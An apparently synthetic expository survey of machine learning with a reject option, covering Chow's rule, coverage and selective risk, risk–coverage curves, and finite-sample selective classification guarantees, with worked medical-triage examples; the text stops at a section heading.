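# Learning to reject: training a predictor and a rejection rule together, in classification and regression

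## Predictors, rejectors and the rule for when to reject

A machine-learning model with a reject option can decline to make a prediction on some inputs. Researchers also call the subject selective prediction, abstention or learning to reject. The option is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. For example, a program might read a patient's test results and report either "disease" or "no disease". Most results point clearly one way, but when they don't, the program can refer the patient to a doctor. This takes the doctor's time and perhaps a further test, but it avoids a probable mistake.

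A model that can reject has a predictor, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the model outputs it. An engineer can fit the predictor first and add the rejector afterwards, or train both at once on a single objective. The main question about joint training is when it is worth the extra work, and answering it requires knowing what the best possible predictor and rejector look like together.

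### The pair and its loss

The predictor h maps each input x to a class or a number. The model accepts x and outputs h(x) when the rejector's value r(x) is positive, and it rejects x when r(x) is zero or negative. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) sets up the two-class problem this way, as a search for a pair (h, r) in which h and r may come from different sets of functions.

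An accepted case costs whatever the prediction loss ℓ(h(x), y) comes to, where y is the true answer. In classification this is usually the 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one. A rejected case costs a fixed amount c, the rejection cost, whether or not the prediction would have been right. The average over all cases is the rejection loss:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) · 1{r(X) > 0} + c · 1{r(X) ≤ 0} ]

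Here E is the average over the distribution of cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Two further quantities describe what a user of the model sees, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define both formally. Coverage is the share of cases that the model accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases alone. They combine into the rejection loss:

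L(h, r) = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × c

Selective risk means little without coverage, since a model that answers only its easiest case can have a selective risk of zero. The rejection cost c sets the trade-off between the two. A user who cannot choose a value for c may instead set a target for coverage or for selective risk.

The conditional risk of a predictor at an input x is its expected loss there, ρ(x) = E[ℓ(h(x), Y) | X = x]. If 30% of patients with a certain set of results have the disease, then predicting "no disease" for those results has a conditional risk of 0.3, and predicting "disease" has 0.7.

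### Chow's rule

The best rejector rejects x when the conditional risk ρ(x), the expected loss from accepting x, exceeds c, the loss from rejecting it. The rejection loss is an average over inputs, so if r can be any function, choosing the action with the smaller expected loss at each x minimizes the average. The function r(x) = c − ρ(x) implements this rule.

The argument works for any fixed predictor. The best pair uses the Bayes-optimal predictor, which picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss at every x and is also the best choice when there is no reject option. Franc and colleagues prove the result for general losses and note that where ρ(x) equals c, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss, so either is optimal. So if the distribution is known and every function is allowed, finding h first and then r works as well as finding them together. Joint training can help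 only if at least one of those two assumptions fails.

The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who derived it for machines that read printed characters. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both of his papers on it, from 1957 and 1970. The 1957 design, written at the Burroughs Corporation for business documents in magnetic ink, had a channel for each possible character, which output the character's prior probability times the probability density of the observed signal given that character. A separate rejection channel output a fixed fraction of the sum of these outputs, and the machine chose the channel with the largest output. With a loss of 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, that fraction is 1 − c, so the machine rejected whenever no character had a probability above 1 − c given the signal.

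The general rule gives the same condition. Under 0–1 loss, the conditional risk of naming a class is 1 minus the probability of that class. The best predictor names the most probable class, so its conditional risk is 1 minus the highest class probability. This is at least c exactly when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. When the two are equal, the rule here rejects, as in Cortes and colleagues, whereas Chow accepted. With c = 0.2, the program in the medical example answers only when it assigns one of its two answers a probability above 80%.

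With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least one half, so the conditional risk never exceeds one half. If c is larger than that, rejecting never gives the lower expected loss. At c = 1/2, only cases with equal class probabilities reach the threshold, and for those a random guess has the same expected loss as a rejection. At c = 0, rejection carries no penalty and the model may as well reject everything. The interesting range for two classes is therefore between 0 and 1/2. For n classes, Chow put the upper limit at 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten digits. Cortes and colleagues add that with unbalanced classes one may cap c lower, at the share of the smallest class. This lower cap is convenient, but the rule does not require it. A disease may affect 5% of patients overall while some individual results remain close to even odds, and for those patients rejection gives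 the lower expected loss at values of c up to nearly one half.

In practice c is calculated from the costs of an error (W_e), a rejection (W_r) and a correct answer (W_c). Chow's 1970 paper gives the threshold as (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c). If a wrong report costs 1,000 euros, a referral 200 and a correct report nothing, c is 0.2. Hjort's *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (1986) wrote the same problem as a table of losses with entries 0, 1 and c, where c is the loss for a decision he called "doubt".

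When some errors have a larger loss than others, the highest class probability is not enough to decide whether to reject, and the rule must use the conditional risk. Suppose c is 0.05 and a patient has a 4% probability of disease. If every error has a loss of 1, the answer "no disease" has a conditional risk of 0.04, which is below c, so the program gives that answer. If a missed disease has a loss of 5 and a false alarm still has a loss of 1, the same answer has a conditional risk of 0.2, which is above c, so the program refers the patient.

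A common shortcut is to reject on some other measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when they are spread out. This is wrong under 0–1 loss because the optimal score is the probability of error, as *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) restates. With two classes, entropy works equally well because both measures rank cases in the same order, but with three the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit and an error probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy, about 1.37 bits, but a lower error probability, 0.4. At c = 0.45, Chow's rule rejects the first case and accepts the second, which no threshold on entropy can do.

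### A worked example

Suppose the test results divide patients into three groups. Easy cases make up 50% of patients, and the predictor errs on 2% of them. Middling cases make up 30%, with an error rate of 15%, and hard cases make up 20%, with an error rate of 40%. Without rejection, the overall error rate is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

At c = 0.2, only the hard cases have a conditional risk above the cost, so the rule rejects them and coverage is 0.8. The accepted groups contribute errors of 0.010 and 0.045, which total 0.055. Dividing this total by the coverage gives a selective risk of 0.069. The rejection loss is 0.055 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.095. At c = 0.1, the conditional risk of the middling cases also exceeds the cost, so the rule accepts only the easy half.

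| Rejection cost | Rejected cases | Coverage | Selective risk | Rejection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reject option | none | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| c = 0.2 | hard | 0.8 | 0.069 | 0.095 |
| c = 0.1 | hard and middling | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

The last two losses can't be compared directly, because part of the drop from 0.095 to 0.060 comes from the lower rejection penalty c. The effect of rejecting more cases is clear only when c is fixed. At c = 0.1, rejecting only the hard cases would give a loss of 0.075, and rejecting the middling ones too lowers it to 0.060. At c = 0.2, rejecting the middling cases too would raise the loss from 0.095 to 0.110, so the result would be worse despite a lower selective risk of 0.020.

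Rejection also discards correct predictions. At c = 0.1 the model rejects half of all patients, and its prediction would have been right for three quarters of them (0.375 of all patients, against 0.125 for whom it would have been wrong). Chow made the same point about character readers, where avoiding one error usually means rejecting more than one character.

Chow's 1970 paper gives a relation that can be used to check the table. Let R(t) be the share of cases that the optimal rule rejects at cost t. The lowest possible rejection loss at cost c is the area under R(t) from t = 0 to t = c. In the example, R(t) is 1 up to 0.02, then 0.5 up to 0.15, then 0.2 up to 0.40. For c = 0.2 the area is 0.02 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.095, as before. Chow saw that this relation could be used to compute the error rate from counts of rejections, without checking which answers were wrong. This works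 only if the probabilities used to decide the rejections are the true ones.

Hellman and Raviv (1970) showed in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the share of cases the rule rejects is at most the error without rejection divided by c, because every rejected case has a conditional risk of at least c. This limit can be loose. Here it is 0.675 for c = 0.2, where the actual share is 0.2. For c = 0.1 it exceeds 1, so it places no restriction on the share.

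### From the rule to a trained model

The true class probabilities are unknown in practice, so designers apply Chow's rule to estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when these estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

In training, the designer picks h or r from a function class, such as all linear functions of the input. Chow's argument assumes a free choice at every x, but changing a linear function at one input changes it at others too. The rejection loss is also hard to minimise, because it jumps when a case flips from right to wrong or from accepted to rejected and stays flat in between. Cortes and colleagues note that minimising it on training data is computationally hard for most function classes. Training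 algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, an easier function that is often convex and lies on or above the rejection loss everywhere. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the rejection loss as the amount of data grows. The standard consistency guarantee assumes a search over all functions, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still do badly when the search is limited to linear functions.

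### Ambiguity and novelty

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to reject. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the predictor cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. The classes may overlap there, as when sick and healthy patients show the same results, or the function class may be too simple to contain the true relation. More data of the same kind does not help in either case. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor is broken or the population has changed since training. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well. The conditional risk is still the right quantity for a novel input, but there are no data from which to estimate it, and a classifier may give such an input a class probability of 0.99. Accordingly, in 1986 Hjort used a "doubt"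 decision for unclear symbols and separate procedures for outliers that belonged to no class.

Some methods produce both kinds of rejection from one mechanism. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, is an example for two classes. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) an empty set counts as a novelty rejection and a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, draw a related line between noise in the data, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance due to too little data, called epistemic. Their rule rejects when the expected regret, meaning the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution, exceeds a set cost. The two rules can disagree completely. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the conditional risk of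 calling the next toss is still one half, and Chow's rule rejects at any c below that; the regret is close to zero, so the epistemic rule accepts. Which of them is wanted depends on whether the user fears wrong answers or answers without enough data behind them. (For regression with squared loss, the conditional risk of the best predictor is the variance of the answer at x.)

### Three designs

Hendrickx and colleagues also sort models by how the predictor and rejector interact on a new case. A separated rejector looks only at the input x and filters cases before they reach the predictor. It works with any predictor and saves computation on the cases it rejects, but it cannot use the predictor's output to detect likely errors, and designers mostly use it for novelty rejection. A dependent rejector does use that output, typically by putting a threshold on a confidence score. This is the easiest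 way to add ambiguity rejection to an existing model, but its quality depends on the quality of the score. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, in a single model that has rejection as one more possible output. Prediction and rejection then influence each other during training, which requires a specially designed algorithm.

The design restricts the order of training only for an integrated model, which has no separate parts to train in sequence. The survey cites work by Asif and Minhas that trains two neural networks together, but the rejector runs on its own after training. Cortes and colleagues also train their predictor h and rejector r together, although r is a function of x alone. In principle, joint training lets the predictor ignore examples that the rejector will remove and fit the rest better, whereas in two-stage training it has to fit them all.

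Training the predictor and rejector together may improve the predictor, which is easy to mistake for a better rejector because both lower the selective risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that large language models trained to abstain seemed to do better than those with a confidence threshold added afterwards, largely because they gave better answers and not because they decided more accurately when to abstain. Feng and colleagues observed the same in 2023 for image and other classifiers with learned rejection.

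## Three ways to state the trade-off between coverage and accuracy

The rejection loss requires a value for c, which many users can't supply. A hospital may not know how many referrals are as bad as one wrong report, but it may know that its doctors have time for one patient in ten, or that a regulator tolerates errors in at most 10% of reports. It can then fix coverage or selective risk and optimise the other. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, proposed both options for two-class problems because the number of rejected cases in his simulations depended heavily on the rejection costs he entered. Franc and colleagues later derived the best predictor and rejector for each option, with any prediction loss and any finite number of classes.

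### The three problems

| Problem | The user sets | The best pair (h, r) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | a rejection cost c | has the lowest rejection loss |
| Risk limit | a limit λ on selective risk | has the highest coverage among pairs with selective risk of at most λ |
| Coverage floor | a floor ω on coverage | has the lowest selective risk among pairs with coverage of at least ω |

Researchers call the risk-limit problem "bounded improvement" and the coverage-floor problem "bounded abstention".

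### One form of solution

Franc and colleagues prove that the solutions to all three problems have the same form if the designer knows the distribution of cases and may use any function as h or r.

The Bayes-optimal predictor is still the best choice under a floor on coverage or a limit on selective risk. Replacing another predictor with it leaves coverage unchanged and cannot raise the selective risk. Other predictors can do equally well, since predictions on rejected cases don't affect the selective risk.

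Suppose the rejector accepts some cases with a conditional risk of 0.40 and rejects an equal share with a conditional risk of 0.15. Swapping them keeps coverage the same and lowers the selective risk. The best rejector therefore accepts cases in order of increasing conditional risk, up to some threshold. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives a similar exchange argument in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the best test between two statistical hypotheses. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies the lemma directly, with "h is right" and "h is wrong" as the hypotheses. The best score is then the probability density of x among the cases h gets right, divided by its density among the cases h gets wrong. Under 0–1 loss, this ratio equals (1 − ρ(x))/ρ(x) times a constant, so a threshold on it accepts the same cases as a threshold on the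 conditional risk ρ(x).

The complete rule has a threshold γ and an acceptance probability τ:

- if ρ(x) < γ, accept;
- if ρ(x) = γ, accept with probability τ;
- if ρ(x) > γ, reject.

In the cost problem this is Chow's rule, with γ equal to c and any value of τ. In the other two problems, γ and τ both depend on the distribution of cases. Franc and Prusa had already proved in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019) that the cost and risk-limit problems share their solutions.

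Random acceptance matters only when a noticeable share of cases has a conditional risk of exactly γ, which is rare with continuous measurements but common with coarse ones, such as a questionnaire with a few possible answers. Even then, the program doesn't have to choose at random, because coverage and selective risk depend only on the total share of tied cases that it accepts. Pietraszek had the same issue with a classifier that combined a strict and a lenient setting of one scoring model and rejected the cases on which they disagreed. Under a given cost, he could always find the best settings among a few corner points of the model's ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives. Under a limit on rejections, the best settings could lie between corners, which can be reached by choosing randomly between neighbouring settings. His program interpolated the threshold instead,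 which gave more stable results.

Like Chow's rule, the threshold rule is optimal for any fixed predictor. If the distribution is known and the functions are unrestricted, replacing the cost with a constraint creates no new reason to train the predictor and the rejection rule together.

### The patient example under a floor and a limit

In the example with three groups of patients, the easy cases (50%) have a conditional risk of 0.02, the middling cases (30%) 0.15 and the hard cases (20%) 0.40. Suppose the doctors can see 10% of patients, which sets a coverage floor of 0.9. The program meets the floor by accepting all the easy and middling cases and half of the hard ones. Its errors total 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.095, so the selective risk is 0.095/0.9 = 0.106. If the program had to treat all hard cases alike, it could meet the floor only by accepting everyone, with a selective risk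 of 0.135.

Suppose instead that the selective risk may not exceed 0.10. The risk for each easy case is 0.08 below this limit, and easy cases are half of all patients, so they leave an error allowance of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.040. The risk for each middling case is 0.05 above the limit, so these cases use 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 of the allowance, which leaves 0.025. Accepting all the hard cases would use 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060. The program can therefore accept 0.025/0.060, or about 42%, of the hard cases, and coverage is 0.883.

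The risk limit in this example is 0.10, but the threshold on conditional risk is 0.40. Franc and colleagues write the threshold as the limit plus a nonnegative number b, here 0.30. The threshold can exceed the limit because the limit applies to an average, in which safe cases offset risky ones. A designer who confused the two and rejected every case with a conditional risk above 0.10 would keep only the easy group. The selective risk would be 0.020, far below the limit, but coverage would fall from 0.883 to 0.5.

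The limit on errors can also be set as a share of all cases, including rejected ones, as in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025). With that share capped at 0.10, the program could accept more than half of the hard group. Coverage would be 0.913, and the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases, would be 0.110. A contract that allows "at most 10% errors" should therefore state whether the percentage is of all cases or only of accepted ones.

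The coverage floor of 0.9 and the selective risk limit of 0.10 both correspond to a rejection cost of 0.40. At that cost, accepting a hard case has the same expected loss as rejecting it, so every coverage from 0.8 to 1 is optimal. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this link between limits and costs to turn a cap on rejections into a cost problem, and searches for the right cost by repeatedly halving an interval. Coverage is 0.8 just below a cost of 0.40 and 1 just above it, so to reach 0.9 the search also needs a rule for accepting some of the tied cases.

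The search also retrains the classifier at every rejection cost it tries. Franc and colleagues raise this as a drawback of methods that build the cost into training, including the joint method of Cortes and colleagues. With a fixed predictor and a separate confidence score, the designer only has to move a threshold when the cost changes. The score only has to rank cases in the same order as the conditional risk.

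### The risk–coverage curve and its area

A user who hasn't settled on a target can use the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the rejection threshold moves. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). In the patient example, selective risk stays at 0.020 up to a coverage of 0.5, then rises to 0.069 at 0.8, 0.106 at 0.9 and 0.135 at full coverage. A user with a coverage floor can read off the selective risk at that coverage, and a user with a risk limit can find the highest coverage at which the curve does not exceed the limit.

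To estimate the curve for a trained model, an evaluator sorts n test cases from most to least confident and computes the selective risk of the first case, the first two, and so on. Take five cases on which the model is right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in order of falling confidence:

| Cases accepted | Last answer added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.4 | 0 |
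| 3 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.400 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve, AURC, is the mean of the last column:

AURC = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/i) (ℓ₁ + … + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th most confident case, and i runs from 1 to n. The five selective risks add up to 0.983, so the AURC is 0.197. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the coverage target is drawn uniformly at random. That makes AURC useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a target. A hospital that needs a coverage of 0.9 should look at the curve near 0.9, since most of the area comes from coverages the hospital will never use.

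The selective risk in the table falls from 0.333 to 0.250 as coverage rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because the model was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. If cases were accepted in order of their true conditional risk, lowest first, the population selective risk could never fall as coverage rose. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that with real confidence scores a stricter threshold may not lower the selective risk. In the table, for example, accepting three cases exceeds a selective risk limit of 0.30, but accepting a fourth brings the risk within it.

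AURC depends on both the predictor and the order of the cases. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the best order (all right answers first) gives 0.130, and a random order gives 0.400 on average. Some evaluators subtract the best order's AURC and report the difference as excess AURC, which is 0.067 in this example. This helps distinguish a better ranking from a better predictor, although changing the predictor can also change the ranking.

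Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is a weighted average of the losses on individual cases. For the whole population, a case's weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than its own. A case at the median gets a weight of 0.69, and one at the 90th percentile gets 2.30. In the five-case sample, the weights from most to least confident are 2.283, 1.283, 0.783, 0.450 and 0.200. The two errors have weights of 0.783 and 0.200, and their sum divided by five is again 0.197. An error on the most confident case would count more than eleven times as much as one on the least confident. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the sample value is generally biased, with an error that shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n) as the sample size n grows, so five cases are enough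 to illustrate the calculation but too few to evaluate a model.

### Choosing what to fix

A user can name a cost when errors and rejections have a common unit, usually money. Franc and colleagues point out that often they don't, as when an error harms a patient and a rejection takes up a doctor's time. Even when both can be measured in money, the calculation should include the mistakes made by the person who takes over a rejected case. Lonkar, who writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, shows that human review is then worthwhile when the model's confidence is below 1 − q − k/W, where q is the reviewer's error rate, k the price of a review and W the loss from an error. In this report's notation, c is q + k/W. If the reviewer errs on 2% of fields and a review costs 5 euros, a field where an error costs 100 euros should go to review below a confidence of 0.93. For a field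 where an error costs 10 euros, the threshold is 0.48, so a single threshold for the whole document would be wrong for at least one of these fields.

A small error in the cost c can change coverage a lot. In the patient example, raising c from 0.14 to 0.16 lifts coverage from 0.5 to 0.8, because the whole middling group has a conditional risk of 0.15. Setting a cost also doesn't limit the doctors' workload. At c = 0.2 the program refers 20% of patients, even if the doctors have time for only 10%.

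*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests of language models should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but harm varies too much between applications and users. A stated penalty can still be better than none, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The proposed scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is a loss of 9 points at t = 0.9. Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds t, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t.

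A model that is told the cost doesn't necessarily apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. These are small models, and Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier test did abstain more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. Applying the threshold outside the model avoids part of the problem, because raising it can then never increase coverage.

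A coverage floor suits a user with a fixed capacity for handling rejected cases. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, gives the example of a security analyst who can check only some of the intrusion alerts that arrive each minute. The floor limits the analyst's workload but not the errors. If the hard group among the patients grows from 20% to 40% while the easy group shrinks to 30%, a program that keeps coverage at 0.9 sees its selective risk rise from 0.106 to 0.19. When the cases are easy, the program still rejects 10% of them because that slightly lowers the selective risk, even if the reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

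A risk limit suits a user who has promised a certain quality, as in Pietraszek's example of a contract that caps the cost of errors. Its weakness is that it limits only the average risk. If the number of easy patients doubled, perhaps because the hospital began screening healthy people, the overall error rate would fall to 0.097. A program with a limit of 0.10 would then make a prediction for every hard patient, at a 40% risk of error, although those patients had not changed. A program that used a referral cost of c = 0.2 instead would still refer them all.

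The average can also hide which kind of error occurs. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a medical triage model in which a correction cut the share of cases sent to human review from 100% to 42.5%. The corrected model released 39% of the patients who had the event it was meant to catch. On average across all patients, the share whose prediction set contained the true answer fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. When one type of error is much worse, the user can limit each type separately. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) maximises coverage under two such limits. The best rule predicts one class when the likelihood ratio between the classes is high and the other when it is low, and rejects in between.

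Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certify or Refuse* that a system can satisfy a risk limit by abstaining on nearly everything, which is why operators often demand a coverage floor as well. The two demands may be incompatible. With the original patient groups, coverage can't exceed 0.883 when selective risk is limited to 0.10, so a coverage floor of 0.9 is impossible. The user then has to relax one of the demands or find a better predictor. Even a feasible limit may be exceeded on new cases if the designer simply picks the threshold that meets it on a sample. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), thresholds chosen this way exceeded the declared limit in up to 73% of trials.

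## Limiting the error on accepted cases with a finite sample

A threshold that only just meets a risk limit on a sample often fails to meet it on new cases, because the designer chose it for its results on that sample, which were partly due to chance. One way to get a guarantee is to answer only where all classifiers that fit the training data agree. Another is to set the threshold on held-out data, which played no part in training, and leave a margin below the limit to allow for chance.

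### Answering only where all classifiers agree

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assume that there is no noise and that the function class H contains a classifier h* that labels every input correctly. A sample of m training cases usually isn't enough to identify h*, since many classifiers in H label all m cases correctly. Their rule uses any one of these classifiers as the predictor h and accepts x only if all of them assign x to the same class.

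Predictions on accepted cases are then never wrong. The true classifier h* makes no mistakes on the training data, so it is among those the rule keeps, and where all of them agree, they agree with h*. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability, wherever new inputs come from, as long as h* still labels them correctly. No other rule with the same certainty can have higher coverage. A rule that accepted an x on which two of the remaining classifiers disagreed would risk an error, because either could be the true one.

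Joint training has no advantage in this setting, because every h with no training errors leads to the same accepted cases and the same answers on them. The designer can use any method to fit such an h first, then the rejection rule.

The cost of certainty is coverage. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · (min(|H|, |X|) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

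where |H| is the number of classifiers and |X| the number of possible inputs. This bound, unlike the zero error, assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. To prove it, suppose the remaining classifiers disagree on more than a share s of cases. Then all m training cases must have missed the region of disagreement, which has a probability of at most (1 − s)^m. Multiplying by the number of sets of classifiers that could remain, at most 2 to the power min(|H|, |X|), and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound.

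Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when a blood marker is above some unknown cutoff, and H contains one classifier per possible cutoff. If the highest value among healthy training patients is 6.1 and the lowest among sick ones is 6.4, every cutoff in between fits the data. The program predicts "no disease" for values up to 6.1 and "disease" for values of 6.4 or more, and it rejects patients whose values fall between the two.

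If the laboratory reports the marker on a ten-step scale, there are 10 possible inputs and 11 distinct cutoffs. With 100 training patients and δ = 0.05, the bound on coverage is 1 − (6.93 + 3.00)/100 = 0.90. On a scale with 1,000 steps, the bound is negative, and so useless, for samples of fewer than 697 patients.

A direct calculation for cutoffs gives a much tighter bound. The gap runs from the nearest training patient below the true cutoff to the nearest one above it. The part on each side of the cutoff contains on average at most 1/(m + 1) of all patients, so with 100 training patients the program rejects at most 2% on average, and at most 4.7% with 95% probability, however fine the scale. The general bound is looser because its proof allows any subset of classifiers to remain after training, whereas the remaining cutoffs always form an unbroken run. For some other classes, the general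 bound is close to the actual rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which each classifier labels a single input positive and the share of rejected cases can grow in proportion to |H|/m.

Infinite classes of classifiers have no general coverage guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, the inputs lie on two facing arcs and the classifiers are straight lines. The region where all remaining lines agree on a class is a polygon that meets the arc only at its corners, so coverage is zero for any sample size. This is a worst case, and the coverage of linear classifiers has a useful lower bound if the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions.

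For linear classifiers, a program can apply the rule with two tests per new case x, without listing every error-free classifier. It adds x to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a linear classifier can still separate the classes. It rejects x if both versions are separable.

### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, usually no classifier is free of errors, and a guarantee of zero risk is out of reach. In 2011, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, aimed instead to match h*, now the classifier in H with the lowest true error. Their rule finds the classifier with the lowest training error and keeps every other classifier whose training error is within a margin μ of it:

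μ = 4 √( 2 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The margin is wide enough that the set contains h* with high probability. The program again accepts x only where the whole set agrees, so with probability at least 1 − δ, it gives the same answers as h* on the accepted cases and has the same selective risk. The guarantee is relative to h*, so if h* is wrong on 20% of the accepted cases, the program is too.

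The lower bound on coverage is 1 − Bθ(2μ)^β. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows as the set admits classifiers less similar to h*. The constants B and β describe the noise, and B = β = 1 is the most favourable case. For cutoffs on a line, d is 1 and θ is 2. With δ = 0.05 and the most favourable noise, the bound guarantees coverage of only about 10% after training on 10,000 cases and about 90% after a million. The rule for noise-free data rejected about 2% of cases after training on 100, so without the assumption of perfect labels, proving high coverage takes far more training data.

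The rule is also hard to compute. Finding the classifier with the lowest training error is already difficult for most classes when the labels are noisy, and the rule needs all the near-best classifiers too. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that it is enough to retrain once for each new x, forcing the classifier to give x the opposite label. If the training error rises by no more than μ, the rule rejects x. Each retraining is still a hard minimisation, so they approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, and ranked the test cases by the rise in training error.

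On six medical datasets, with 100 training cases each, this ranking gave lower selective risk than distance from the decision boundary on five and about the same on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, rejection by distance never brought the error below 8%, while the error under this ranking fell to zero as rejection increased. The guarantee doesn't cover the approximation, though, and a longer treatment, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015), still relied on an approximation.

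### Least-squares regression

*Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) applied the same idea to regression with squared loss. Two regressors almost never predict exactly the same value, so the rule accepts x when every near-best regressor predicts a value within ε of h(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, h is then within ε of the best regressor h* at every accepted input, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average difference. If the function class is convex (any weighted average of two of its members is also a member), the rule needs only two extra fits per new case. One fit forces the prediction at x to be h(x) + ε, the other forces it to be h(x) − ε, and the rule rejects x if either fit has nearly as low a training error as h.

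For linear regression the calculation is exact and cheap. When the training inputs, as rows of a matrix X, determine the coefficients uniquely, their bound simplifies to

|h*(x) − h(x)| ≤ √( (σ² − 1) · RSS · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x )

where RSS is the sum of squared training errors and σ is a factor that limits how far training error and true error can differ. Only the last term depends on x, and it is large for inputs unlike the training data. The rejector therefore ranks cases by how unusual they are and ignores how much the answer varies at x. Like Franc and Paplham's epistemic rule, it accepts a very noisy case if the training set has plenty of similar inputs. In published results for five datasets with 30 training cases each, this ranking gave lower test error than distance to the nearest training case on four and about the same on the fifth.

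### One region per class

In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) look directly for the largest region of inputs for each class that contains few cases of other classes. The model rejects any input outside all these regions. They chose this approach because, in their reading of the literature, jointly trained rejectors had barely beaten a confidence threshold on an ordinary classifier.

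The problem is hard because the regions should not overlap, which ties the classes together. Gangrade and colleagues drop this requirement, solve a separate problem for each class, and then assign any overlap to one of the classes. Every case in an overlap is an error for at least one of the regions, so if errors are limited to ε, the method's coverage is at most 2ε below the best possible.

In their example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of class 1 is x itself. The best regions are x ≤ √ε for one class and x > 1 − √ε for the other, which give a coverage of 2√ε, or 0.2 at ε = 0.01. The 1% limit is on errors as a share of all cases, including rejected ones, so the selective risk is 0.01/0.2 = 5%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also count errors over all questions in *BARS*, where they prove a bound for language models that answer by majority vote over repeated samples.

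With n training cases, the size and error of each region will, with high probability, differ from their targets by at most a term of order √(d ln n / n). The error may exceed its limit by that much. Like the other guarantees for learned regions, this one holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

### A threshold for a coverage target

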